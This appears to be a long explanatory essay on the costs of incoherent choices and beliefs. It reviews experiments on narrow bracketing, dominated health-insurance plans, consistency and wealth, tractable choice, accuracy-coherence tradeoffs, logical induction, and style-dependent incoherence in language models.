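Many people prefer a certain gain to a gamble but would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, so they choose A and D. The opposite choices, B and C, are 10p better whatever happens:

| Choices | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
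|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

The participants were mostly students in London. Rabin and Weizsäcker told them the day before that they would receive £22 for attending, so that a loss would feel like losing their own money. Of the 53 who played for real stakes, 28% chose A and D. When another 45 people saw the four possible combinations with the amounts already added up, none chose A and D. This is good evidence that people in the first group didn't prefer the worse combination.

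Someone can fall into this trap even if their preferences fit a utility function within each decision. On average, B is worth £2.50, so a person who prefers A gives up 10p to avoid risk. D loses an average of £7.50, the same as C, so a person who prefers D gives up nothing to avoid risk. But D is B with £10 subtracted from each outcome. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that whenever the amount someone would give up to avoid a gamble changes in this way, narrow bracketing will cost them money in some pair of independent decisions. The more that amount changes, the more they can lose.

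People who judge choices separately are always safe from picking a dominated combination only if they would give up the same amount to avoid a gamble whenever the same sum is added to or subtracted from all its outcomes. Economists widely agree that such preferences aren't the best description of people. An investor who becomes more willing to take risks as their gains grow is also vulnerable. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that even people who pay some attention to the combined outcome can choose a dominated combination if they have a slight tendency to judge choices separately.

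In the laboratory, though, the mistake was common but cost little. If 28% of people lose 10p, the average loss is less than 3p. The researchers also asked a representative sample of Americans about larger, hypothetical choices. In one problem, people first chose whether to accept a coin flip between losing $500 and winning $600. They then chose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. About half refused the first coin flip and accepted the second, which leaves them $50 worse off on average than the opposite choices. But 29% still chose the worse combination when they saw the combined outcomes, so narrow bracketing can account for only some of the mistakes in that problem. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this result.

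They did not estimate how often people face pairs like these in everyday life. Someone who makes enough varied decisions will probably face at least one, but might still lose only a few pounds as a result.

### Paying more for the same insurance

Some dominated choices outside the laboratory cost hundreds of dollars a year. Many US employers let staff choose between health plans with different deductibles, the amounts people must pay for care before the insurance starts to contribute. Suppose one plan costs $1,400 a year and has a $1,000 deductible, and an otherwise identical plan costs $2,400 and has a $500 deductible. The second plan costs $1,000 more but saves at most $500 on care, so whoever chooses it will be at least $500 worse off, however much care they need.

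Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, examined the choices of 23,894 employees at a US firm that offered a large menu of health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the cost of care they left to the employee. Nearly every plan with a low deductible was a worse deal than an otherwise identical plan with a high one, whatever care the employee needed. Most employees still chose a dominated plan. Their extra spending equaled 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose.

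The firm's prices weren't especially unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the other at roughly half of firms, and that employees who choose it can typically expect to save more than $500 a year.

This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the employees. Liu and Sydnor suggest that employers pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans. If people with large medical bills tend to pick the low deductible, that plan will cost more to run and its premium will rise. A healthy employee who picks it then helps to pay for colleagues' care. Much of the money the employee loses therefore goes to other people, unlike the fuel that the two drivers burn.

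People can choose badly even when they have few options. In The Conversation, researchers described a Midwestern university that offered its employees two plans, identical except for their costs. Almost a quarter of about 2,300 employees chose the plan that left them worse off.

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, found that the average school district employee in their Oregon data could have saved $600 by switching to a cheaper plan. People may reasonably pay extra for protection against a large bill, so the $600 isn't necessarily the cost of a dominated choice. But the researchers also found that employees weighed a dollar of premiums differently from a dollar of other medical costs. A person who does this will pass up ways to spend less on the two together.

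### Incoherence, ignorance or saving effort?

None of these insurance choices alone proves that someone is incoherent. An employee who thinks a low deductible also gives access to better doctors may be wrong but coherent, like an overconfident gym member. Someone who decides that comparing the plans is too much trouble may also be coherent. But if an employee understands both plans, has time to compare them and still pays $1,000 to save at most $500, the choice is much harder to explain with a utility function for money.

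One way to find out is to explain the options and see whether people change their minds. Bhargava and colleagues did something similar with a series of hypothetical choices. They found that employees made dominated choices mainly because they didn't understand health insurance, rather than because of the size of the menu or an informed dislike of high deductibles. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment, by contrast, the options were simple, and adding up the amounts was enough to remove the mistake.

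*Little Learning, Large Inertia* (Liu and Zou, 2026) compares new and existing customers of basic health insurance in Switzerland, where the law standardizes the benefits. New customers must pick a deductible, but existing ones can keep last year's. Existing customers were 14 percentage points more likely to have a dominated deductible. Liu and Zou also found that older customers stick with their choices more because they have been in the market longer, not because of their age. Abaluck and Gruber found a subtler kind of inertia in Oregon. When employees did switch, they were too likely to pick a plan listed near their old one on the spreadsheet that compared the options.

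If people are only saving effort, they should take more care when they have more to lose. The households surveyed by Andre and colleagues said they would drop their simple rules for larger amounts. In a second survey, people who relied on the rules were also less likely to say they would think carefully about the decision. Rabin and Weizsäcker found no such improvement. With hypothetical payoffs, 34% of their participants chose the dominated pair at the original amounts, and 54% did when the amounts were 100 times as large. This is weak evidence about real decisions, because the participants had nothing to gain by thinking harder.

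Effort is a less convincing explanation for the larger insurance losses. If comparing two plans takes two hours and the better one saves $500, the employee saves $250 per hour of effort, and may save the same amount again the next year without more work. Someone might still sensibly skip the comparison if they didn't know they could save so much, but then the cause is partly ignorance.

The same people may make several of these mistakes. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records and a survey from a large public university, and finds that people in dominated health plans were also more likely to leave employers' contributions to their retirement savings unclaimed. If these mistakes tend to occur together, they might affect how much wealth people build up, but the link alone doesn't show whether the cause is incoherence, poor understanding of finance or a dislike of paperwork.

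### Mistakes that add up

A small loss can stay small over many years if the mistakes cancel. In Andre and colleagues' model, households that save every small windfall end up no richer than those that spend every one. Large, lasting changes in income affect wealth much more, and households eventually rethink their plans, so the differences in saving disappear.

Suppose someone makes 100 mistakes of $10 each in deciding how much to save. If each mistake is equally likely to be too much or too little, their savings will typically be off by about $100. If every mistake is in the same direction, they will be off by $1,000. If the payoff is smooth, so that the loss grows with the square of the error, the loss is about 100 times as large in the second case.

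Mistakes cancel this way only if the total is all that matters. A patient who takes a double dose of medicine one day and none the next has taken the right amount overall, but may be ill on both days.

The loss also depends heavily on whether the agent can reverse its choice. An employee can leave a dominated health plan the next time the employer offers a choice, which can limit the loss to a year's overspending. But most of the employees Bhargava and colleagues studied didn't move to a better plan the following year. The two drivers can turn round at any time, but that also lets them undo each other's progress.

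When an action is irreversible, even a rare change of preference can be disastrous. A landowner might want to keep an old forest but have a 1% chance each morning of waking up determined to sell the timber. If selling takes weeks, the landowner will put up a "for sale" sign three or four times a year and take it down the next day. If a crew can fell the whole forest in an afternoon, the chance that it is still standing after a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%.

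## Do people who choose more consistently do better in life?

If small mistakes add up over many years, people who choose more consistently should end up better off than similar people who don't. Researchers have tested this by scoring people's consistency in an experiment or survey and comparing the scores with outcomes such as wealth. In a large Dutch study, more consistent people were richer. But a study of economists found that consistent beliefs were no more accurate than inconsistent ones, and in a Canadian experiment inconsistent people earned more.

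### Twenty-five choices in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, recruited people from a panel of more than 2,000 Dutch households that regularly answer online surveys. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 adults divided points between a blue account and a red one, and the computer randomly chose which account would count. The number of blue points they had to give up for each red point changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid each person 25 euro cents for every point in the account that counted.

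Suppose that in one round a red point costs as much as two blue ones, and a person can afford 100 blue points, 50 red points or a mixture. They choose 20 blue and 40 red. In another round a blue point costs as much as two red ones, and they choose 40 blue and 20 red. Each time, the other round's mixture would have cost only 80% of their budget. The two choices violate GARP, so the person's Afriat index, which scores how nearly choices fit a utility function, can't be above 0.80. Each choice was also worse than another the person could afford. In the first round, 40 blue and 30 red points would have given them an even chance of 40 or 30 points instead of 40 or 20.

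The average Afriat index was 0.88, equivalent to wasting about 12% of the budget. About 23% of people had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who chose at random, and these simulated people scored 0.66 on average. All of them violated GARP, unlike the random shoppers in the supermarket study, so a high score in this experiment is unlikely to be due to chance.

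As in the supermarket data, consistency varied with income. People in households earning at least €5,000 a month scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those in households earning under €2,500, after controlling for other characteristics. The most educated group scored 2.6 points higher than the least educated, men scored 2.4 points higher than women, and people under 35 scored 5.1 points higher than those aged 65 or over. But all these characteristics together explained only about 7% of the variation in scores, so they do little to predict how consistently a person will choose.

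A high score doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who always puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score of 1, even though they often buy the more expensive points and could have had a better gamble for the same money. Only 29 people did this or came close.

### Wealthier households were more consistent

The panel also records each household's savings, shares, property, business assets and debts. Choi and colleagues compared households' net wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of whoever managed the household's finances, controlling for household income and the manager's age, sex, education, occupation and family situation. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13 on the index) was associated with 18% more wealth, or about €17,000 for a household with the median wealth of €93,000. Other versions of the analysis gave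 figures between 15% and 19%.

This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%. The main analysis also left out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, because it used the logarithm of wealth, which isn't defined for negative numbers. When the researchers measured wealth in euros and included these households, the link was still large but no longer significant at the 5% level.

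Part of the difference was in housing. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home. Dutch tax law strongly favoured homeowners with mortgages, so buying may have been a good financial decision that consistent people were more likely to make. But a household that happened to buy before prices rose would be richer regardless of how consistently it chose.

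### Does consistency itself make people richer?

Consistency could affect wealth directly, and a little waste would be enough to produce an 18% gap. A household that saves 10% of its income could save a fifth more by cutting waste equal to 2% of its income. Inconsistent grocery shopping alone probably doesn't waste that much, since a typical household in the supermarket study could have lost only about 1% of its food spending to an exploiter.

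Choi and colleagues instead interpret the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions, which would help people in many situations where their consistency isn't at stake. They therefore tried to rule out other reasons why consistent people might be richer.

The result barely changed after accounting for income two and four years earlier, so higher past earnings among consistent people don't seem to explain it. It also barely changed after accounting for people's willingness to take risks, their conscientiousness or how long they expected to live.

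Intelligence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Some participants had taken a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. One question asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Each additional correct answer went with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for test scores reduced the link between consistency and wealth from 18% to about 16%. But three questions are a crude measure of intelligence, and the researchers had to assume an average score for people who hadn't taken the test. A better measure might reduce the link further.

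Careless people might both score badly in the experiment and manage their money badly. How long people took to choose was almost unrelated to their scores, which is some evidence against this, although slow people aren't always careful. Another team had already given many of the same people a different experiment and estimated how often each person chose at random. People who chose at random less often were also richer, by 17% for each standard deviation. When Choi and colleagues included both measures, the link between the Afriat index and wealth was somewhat smaller and no longer significant at the 5% level.

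Wealth might make people more consistent. Dividing points between two risky accounts is much like dividing savings between two investments, and people with savings have had more practice at that. The study measured consistency once and didn't test whether wealth or consistency came first.

Studies of schooling provide stronger evidence about causes, but they measure whether education makes people more consistent, not whether consistency improves their lives. In Malawi, Kim and colleagues studied a programme that gave randomly chosen girls a year of financial support for secondary school. They reported in 2018 that four years later these girls made more consistent choices than the others. In England, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce compared people born just before and just after the cut-off for a 1972 reform that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. The reform increased people's education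 and incomes, but the researchers found no measurable effect on the quality of their decisions, including how consistent they were.

In the evidence so far, people who choose more consistently are somewhat wealthier than others with similar incomes and education, but nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from consistency itself.

### Many biases in the same people

A single experiment might miss other kinds of incoherence. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, tested 845 Americans for 17 biases twice, about three years apart. Three of their measures concerned inconsistent or dominated choices. Two of these came from a version of the Dutch experiment, and the third measured narrow bracketing. Many of the remaining biases, such as overconfidence, can be mistakes without being incoherent.

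The median person had 10 of the 17 biases, and about 95% of people had at least six. The number of biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups. If these biases were ruinous, it would be hard to explain why many educated people have so many of them.

People with stronger cognitive skills tended to have fewer biases, with an average correlation of −0.25. But when Stango and Zinman grouped traits that tend to occur together, inconsistent and dominated choices were grouped with poor memory and were mostly distinct from cognitive skills. They suggest that people who remember less may learn less from their mistakes and so keep making poor choices. Such groups of traits also helped predict people's financial decisions, finances and well-being, mostly in the expected direction.

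These results make it less likely that the Dutch study was just measuring intelligence. They also provide another possible explanation, because a forgetful person can lose money by missing a payment even if their choices are coherent. Only one task's payment depended on people's answers, so some may have answered the others carelessly, but the researchers used the repeated measurements to allow for such errors.

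Psychologists have studied this more directly by combining several tests into a score for "decision-making competence" and asking people what has gone wrong in their lives. In 2007, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff reported that people with higher scores had experienced fewer of the bad events that poor decisions can cause, even after controlling for cognitive ability. But only some of their tests measured coherence. In an earlier study by Parker and Fischhoff, people who did badly on such tests took more harmful risks. Arkes and colleagues point out that this study didn't link the coherence errors specifically to worse outcomes.

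### Economists' beliefs about prostate cancer

Coherent probabilities protect someone from a Dutch book, but they can still be badly wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, asked whether people with incoherent probabilities also tend to have inaccurate ones. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, nearly all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer.

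The interviewer told each man that about 5% of men in their 50s without symptoms test positive and 2.5% have prostate cancer. Each man then had to estimate the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive.

These estimates have to be consistent with each other. Out of 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If 17 men both test positive and have cancer, the chance of cancer after a positive test is 17/50, or 34%, and the chance that the test detects a cancer is 17/25, or 68%, which match published estimates. But however many men are in both groups, the second chance must be twice the first. An economist who answered 10% and 20% would be consistent but far from the truth.

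Only 24 of the men were perfectly consistent. Another 45, a third of the group, failed a basic test of coherence, even though they were highly trained and the subject was close to their own work. They gave answers that no coherent person could give, such as a chance of cancer above 50% after a positive test. The chance can be at most 50%, because at most 25 of the 50 men who test positive could have cancer.

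To measure accuracy, Berg and colleagues asked separately for an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men with usable answers, inconsistency and inaccuracy had practically no correlation (−0.04). The perfectly consistent men, who included the two least accurate, were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5 and the others by about 2.5, though chance could explain that difference.

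This is good evidence against a strong link, because the study would have had about a 97% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33. But the Dutch link between consistency and wealth is weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1 after allowing for the other characteristics. A study of 125 people would detect a correlation that small only about one time in five, so the two results are compatible.

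The test of accuracy was also narrow, since it depended on two medical facts that someone who has never read them can't work out by being consistent. Consistency may help more when people have to combine many pieces of information. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, have done as well as or better than other people on laboratory tests of coherence.

Inconsistency also didn't predict whether the men had taken the PSA test. Their doctors seem to have mattered more. Men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it, other things being equal, and only about a third of all the men said they had weighed the pros and cons. If people copy an adviser's decision, its quality depends on the adviser, even if their own probabilities are inconsistent. But the researchers didn't measure the men's health or any financial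 loss, so we can't tell from this study whether inconsistent men fared worse.

### When inconsistent people earned more

In *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices involving risk. One choice was between $65 today and $78 in a year, and another was between $65 in a year and $78 in two years. Someone who takes the earlier payment in one case and the later payment in the other is time-inconsistent, because both choices offer $13 more for waiting another year. By this kind of test, 758 people were inconsistent at least once.

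The researchers added up the expected value of each person's 72 choices, discounting later payments by 5% a year. On average, time-inconsistent people had totals $213 higher than consistent people. People the researchers classified as violating expected utility theory had totals $112 higher than those who didn't. People did not take home these totals, which cover every choice they faced.

Patience explains much of the $213. The experiment offered returns of up to 200% a year for waiting, so choosing $195 in a year over $65 today added about $121 to a person's total. Many of the consistent people were consistently impatient. In one comparison, 36% of them always took the earlier payment, even when waiting a month would have earned them almost $11 on $65. Many of the inconsistent people were impatient when they could have money today but patient when both payments were a year or more away,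 so they earned more.

The experiment therefore compared people with different preferences, rather than people with the same preferences who differed only in consistency. A person who always wants money as soon as possible may get exactly what they want and still have a low total. By the standard in the first section, which measures losses by the agent's own values, that person has lost nothing. To find out how inconsistency affects earnings, we would need to compare people who were equally patient on average.

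The experiment's measure of inconsistency also made people with extreme preferences look consistent. Suppose someone needs a return of 400% to wait if the earlier payment is today, but only 250% if it is next year. Their preferences are inconsistent, but they would refuse every offer in the experiment and so receive a perfect score.

The $112 difference has a further problem. Most of the people whom the researchers counted as violating expected utility theory did so on a single pair of questions. A typical example is someone who prefers a certain $60 to an even chance of $120 or nothing, but prefers an even chance of $80 or $40 to a certain $60. This person avoids one risk and seeks another, but a utility function can allow both choices:

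| Amount | $0 | $40 | $60 | $80 | $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

The certain $60 has a utility of 55. The gamble on $120 has an expected utility of 50, and the gamble on $80 or $40 has one of 60. This utility function has an odd shape, but the person isn't incoherent. The two questions accounted for 422 of the 553 people whom the researchers classified as violators, so much of the $112 may have nothing to do with incoherence. About half of the $112 also disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much risk people took.

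Another result looks like a mistake in the data. Six months later, 156 people answered the same 72 questions again, and the paper reports that they typically changed about 57 of their answers. Almost all the questions had two options, so people who tossed a coin each time would have changed only about 36. The researchers may have counted the answers that stayed the same instead.

The study does show that a person can be consistent and still turn down a great deal of money. It doesn't claim that inconsistency is always good, and it cites evidence that people can protect themselves from it. In an experiment at a bank in the Philippines, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that customers with inconsistent preferences over time were especially likely to choose a savings account that restricted their withdrawals, even though it paid no extra interest. Someone who restricts their own withdrawals may save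 as much as a consistent person but would still score low for consistency in the laboratory.

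## When does removing incoherence cost more than living with it?

The bank customers in the Philippines protected their savings without making their preferences consistent. To become consistent, an agent has to find the conflicts among its beliefs and preferences, decide what to change, and sometimes give up a method that served it well. Doing so can leave it worse off than staying incoherent.

### How the work of checking grows

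An agent with n beliefs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 4,950 pairs for 100 beliefs. But comparing pairs isn't enough to find every inconsistency. Suppose someone believes that Ann or Bob will come to dinner, that Ann won't come, and that Bob won't come. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

The simplest way to check n claims jointly is to go through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. For 100 claims, that is about 10³⁰ combinations, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Each extra claim would double the time. Cleverer methods skip most of the combinations and often work well, but no known method is fast in every case.

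Preferences raise a similar problem. Each household's 26 supermarket baskets allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that the median money pump index, like the average, is hard to compute. But a standard algorithm can check whether the purchases contain any violation in roughly n³ steps for n baskets, which is fewer than 18,000 steps for 26. So an agent can quickly find out whether it has a cycle, even if it can't examine all of them.

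### Which coherent agents can choose quickly?

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks which expected-utility maximizers could make their choices in a reasonable time. The agent faces many decisions at once, like an investor deciding about each of dozens of assets. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already have more than a billion combinations. Camara calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of the options. The results assume that certain well-studied problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe.

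Suppose first that the outcomes are interchangeable, as dollars from different assets are. Camara proves that maximizing expected utility is then tractable only if the utility function is a simple sum:

**u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)**

An agent with this utility function loses nothing by making each decision in isolation. But an investor who cares about total income has such a function only if they are indifferent to risk. A risk-averse investor can't be both perfectly coherent and reasonably fast on every set of options. This gives people with limited time a reason to judge choices separately, even though Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that doing so can lead to dominated combinations.

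When the outcomes aren't interchangeable, the agent can allow for some connections between decisions. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to buy a winter coat. The need for sunscreen and the need for a coat depend on location, but not directly on each other. The consumer can therefore work out the best purchases for each location separately and then compare locations. Methods like this stay fast only if the network of connected decisions is sparse enough. Camara measures how connected the network is by merging connected decisions into clusters and finding the largest number of clusters that are all linked to one another. That number must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

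An agent whose real goal doesn't have this structure can act on a simpler utility function and stay coherent, or it can pursue its real goal with a rule of thumb that breaks the axioms. An example adapted from Camara's proof shows how much an agent can lose by choosing the first option. The agent makes 98 decisions, each between a private ticket and a shared one, and its satisfaction is the square root of its total winnings. Each private ticket has a 1% chance of paying $1, and no two private tickets can both pay. There is a 2% chance that all the shared tickets pay $1 each, and this happens only when no private ticket pays.

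| Tickets chosen | Winnings | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 98 shared | 2% chance of $98 | 0.20 |
| 98 private | 98% chance of $1 | 0.98 |
| 1 shared, 97 private | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

An agent that judges each decision separately always takes the shared ticket, because 2% is better than 1%. It ends up with a fifth of the satisfaction it could have had. With 10,000 decisions and correspondingly rarer events, it would get about 2%.

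A *greedy* agent makes its decisions in order, considering what it has already chosen but not what is still to come. It takes a shared ticket first. A second shared ticket would add 0.008 to its expected satisfaction and a private one 0.01, so it takes private tickets from then on and reaches the best possible result.

A coherent agent could do as well by maximizing the square root directly, but it has no fast way to do that for every set of options. Camara proves that any fast agent that satisfies the expected utility axioms will, on some sets of options, get a share of the best payoff that falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The greedy agent always gets at least half, however many decisions there are, but its choices violate continuity because it behaves as if earlier decisions had absolute priority over later ones. An agent could work out both the coherent choice and the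 greedy one and keep whichever is better. It would never do worse than the coherent agent and would always get at least half the best payoff, but no single utility function would fit its choices.

One objection is that these guarantees concern the worst case, and most decisions are easier. A method might find the best choice within a minute 99% of the time and settle for something worse in the remaining 1%. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara accepts that such a method may be reasonable but replies that it isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. This defends the theorem, but an agent that broke the axioms in only one decision out of a hundred could escape the dilemma and still look coherent almost all the time.

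### Better rules that produce cycles

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time often have to choose between coherent methods and accurate ones. He compares two ways of buying a car.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One buyer always takes the cheapest car and looks at safety only to break a tie. This buyer's choices never form a cycle, but the buyer would give up three safety stars to save $10. A second buyer takes the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. This is usually a better way to buy a car, but it leads the buyer to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The employer in Tversky's example has the same kind of cycle when choosing between job candidates.

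The example compares only two crude rules. A buyer who decided that a star was worth $500 would rank the cars A, C, B, which avoids the cycle and still takes safety into account. Thorstad answers that an agent with limited time often can't weigh everything. That is more convincing for a choice among a hundred cars with fifty features each than among three cars with two features each.

Agents can also become incoherent by making decisions in different ways at different times. Thorstad imagines a shopper who carefully compares muesli and granola once, chooses the muesli, and then buys it out of habit. Over the following months the muesli boxes shrink and their price rises. One week the shopper buys muesli although the granola is ten cents off. The next week they compare the two again and buy granola at full price. Neither their tastes nor the cereals have changed since the week before, so the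 two choices conflict. A shopper who never compared the cereals again would be more consistent, but would keep buying the muesli despite its smaller boxes and higher price.

Thorstad's case rests on examples like these, and he doesn't measure how often the trade-off occurs. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, tested one version of it in the laboratory. Participants watched pairs of bars flash up on the left and right of a screen and had to say which side's bars were taller on average. The researchers found that people tend to discount the shorter bar in each pair. This habit can produce cycles among options that are equally good:

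| Option | First bar | Second bar | Third bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A has the taller bar in two of its three comparisons with B, B has it in two of three with C, and C has it in two of three with A. If someone counts each shorter bar at half its height, A beats B by 5.5 to 4.5, and B beats C and C beats A by the same score. In the experiment designed to test for cycles, 11 of 21 participants violated transitivity by the majority standard that Tversky used, but only three did by the stricter triangle inequality.

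Discounting the shorter bars loses information, but it can protect a decision from *late noise*, random error added while the brain is summing the evidence. Suppose one side's bars are 6, 6 and 6 and the other's are 5, 5 and 5, so the true totals differ by 3. If late noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 6 to the difference, someone who weights all the bars equally picks the taller side 69% of the time. Someone who halves the shorter bars gets 18 against 7.5, a difference of 10.5, and picks correctly 96% of the time.

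The rule sometimes favours the side with the lower total. With bars of 4, 4 and 6 against 5, 5 and 1, it favours the second side, which totals 11 to the first side's 14. In the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the rule's benefit outweighed these mistakes when late noise was high. Without late noise, counting every bar fully worked best. The rule's advantage also shrank when the bars themselves were noisier, because the side that won more comparisons was then less likely to be the taller one.

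People whose choices suggested more late noise also discounted the shorter bars more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. A later study, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, found a similar but weaker relationship. These results fit the idea that people adapt the rule to their own noise, but don't prove it.

The rule is best only for an agent that can't reduce its noise in another way, so a machine that adds numbers exactly gains nothing from it. Amplifying both sides equally would also reduce the effect of late noise, and Tsetsos and colleagues rule this out only because they assume that the brain lacks the resources to do it.

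### What partial repair is worth

Even an agent that can't become fully coherent may gain by getting closer to coherence. Thorstad summarizes results by the philosopher Julia Staffel showing that, for a range of ways to score accuracy, moving incoherent probabilities in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones makes them more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

Take the agent that gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and what happened, is the same in either weather:

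| Probabilities | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.2600 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.2525 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.2500 |

Going halfway to coherence brings three quarters of the improvement, so an agent for which each step takes the same effort has good reason to stop early.

Thorstad points out that these results compare sets of beliefs and leave out how the agent arrived at them, so they need not contradict his trade-off. An agent that is given the nearest coherent probabilities should accept them, but one that has to find them itself may need to switch to a simpler, possibly less accurate method of forming beliefs. The gain can also be small if the repaired probabilities are still far from the truth, as some of the economists' consistent answers about prostate cancer were.

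### Safety from opponents with limited time

Exploiters also have to search for inconsistencies, so an agent could aim to be safe only from opponents with realistic limits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed this idea for beliefs about mathematics and logic in *Logical Induction*. Full coherence is especially unrealistic there, because it requires an agent to be as sure of a distant digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

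As in a Dutch book, the agent has to buy and sell tickets at its stated probabilities, and each ticket pays $1 if its statement is true. A slow process keeps publishing new proofs. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Every ticket after that brings a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader's total gain grows without limit.

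Here, a trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A gain or loss is possible if the proofs published so far haven't ruled it out. A *logical inductor* is an agent that no trader can exploit if the trader must compute its strategy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an agent exists and describe a program that would implement one.

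A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent only in the limit of infinite time. On any given day, it assigns probability zero to all but finitely many statements, including infinitely many true ones. But it learns patterns long before anyone proves them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor eventually learns to predict, before each new run has finished, that the output will be one of these numbers.

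The guarantee shows that an agent can avoid unlimited exploitation without ever being coherent, but it sets no maximum on the agent's losses. An agent that lost $1 million to a trader and then stopped losing would still satisfy the guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the proven limits on how long learning takes are poor, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

The limit on traders is adjustable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same idea, says the exact definition of an efficient trader isn't crucial. An agent that has to resist only faster, simpler traders can be simpler and faster too, but it will miss more patterns.

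### A ladder of opponents

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) places opponents on a ladder according to how many statements they can bet on at once. An opponent on the second rung can combine two statements, such as "it will rain" and "it won't rain", or the same statement in two different wordings. An opponent on the third rung can combine three, such as two claims and the claim that both are true. An agent is safe on a rung if no opponent there can guarantee a profit above some small amount.

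Checking whether every group of a given size is coherent takes polynomial time, but checking whether all the statements are coherent together is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The work also grows quickly with group size, since 100 statements contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 17 trillion groups of ten.

Some inconsistencies show up only when many beliefs are checked together. Suppose exactly one of eleven candidates will win an election, and an agent gives each a 10% chance. Any ten of these probabilities could be right, but all eleven add up to 110%. To be sure of a profit, an opponent has to sell the agent a ticket on every candidate, each paying $1 if that candidate wins. The opponent then makes 10 cents on tickets with a total face value of $11, or less than 1 cent per dollar. With two candidates at 55% each, the probabilities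 would also add up to 110%, but the opponent would make 5 cents per dollar. Some logical puzzles, though, can hide large inconsistencies.

Dragonevskiy also proves that a language model can be incoherent because it predicts text well. Suppose half of the statements in its training text on some question come from an author who says yes, and half from one who says no. The first author writes 70% of their statements formally and 30% casually, and the second does the reverse. The best possible predictor of the next word will give "yes" a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. If the model trades at these probabilities, someone can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is yes for 30 cents by asking casually, then sell it back for 70 cents by asking formally. They make 40 cents whatever the right answer is. More training data would not remove the incoherence, because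 the prediction is already as good as it can be.

The style is evidence about who is writing, and Dragonevskiy agrees that using it is not an error in predicting the text. But when a user picks the style, that choice is not evidence about whether the answer is yes. Removing the inconsistency, however, would make the model worse at predicting the text. Encoding the training text would take 1 bit per answer with a model that answered 0.5 in both styles, compared with 0.88 bits with the better predictor.

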